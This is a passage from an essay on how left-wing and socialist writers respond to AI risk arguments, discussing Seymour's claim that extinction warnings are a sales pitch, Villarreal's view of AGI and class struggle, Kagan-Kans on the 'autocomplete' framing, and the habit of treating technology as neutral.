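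In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their work and drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. But a warning can attract investors and still be correct, and the argument has little force against successionists, who are not issuing warnings. Villarreal (2026) takes the opposite view in *Marxism in the Age of AI*. He accepts that there is an AI bubble, but thinks the present technology is on course for artificial general intelligence and that its arrival will begin a new phase of class struggle. He says scepticism about AI has warped the judgment of otherwise hard-headed people on the left.

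*The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), an essay first published in Transformer, quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI as saying that the left "completely abdicated" its part in debating humanity's long-range future. Kagan-Kans traces the popular left-wing belief that chatbots merely autocomplete sentences to the work of critical academics. If he is right, Mason has probably blamed the wrong theory. The claim that a machine only completes sentences, while people really understand them, defends human uniqueness. Leif Weatherby calls this remainder humanism, and it has reassured people that they need not think about machine successors at all.

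The older socialist habit of treating technology as neutral may also have contributed. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* criticises socialists for assuming that they can put the same technology to better use once they have better institutions. The Pope, who writes that technology is never neutral, is more suspicious of it than they are. A socialist who thinks technology is neutral will fight the owners of a superintelligence, but may see no danger in the machine itself once the workers own it.
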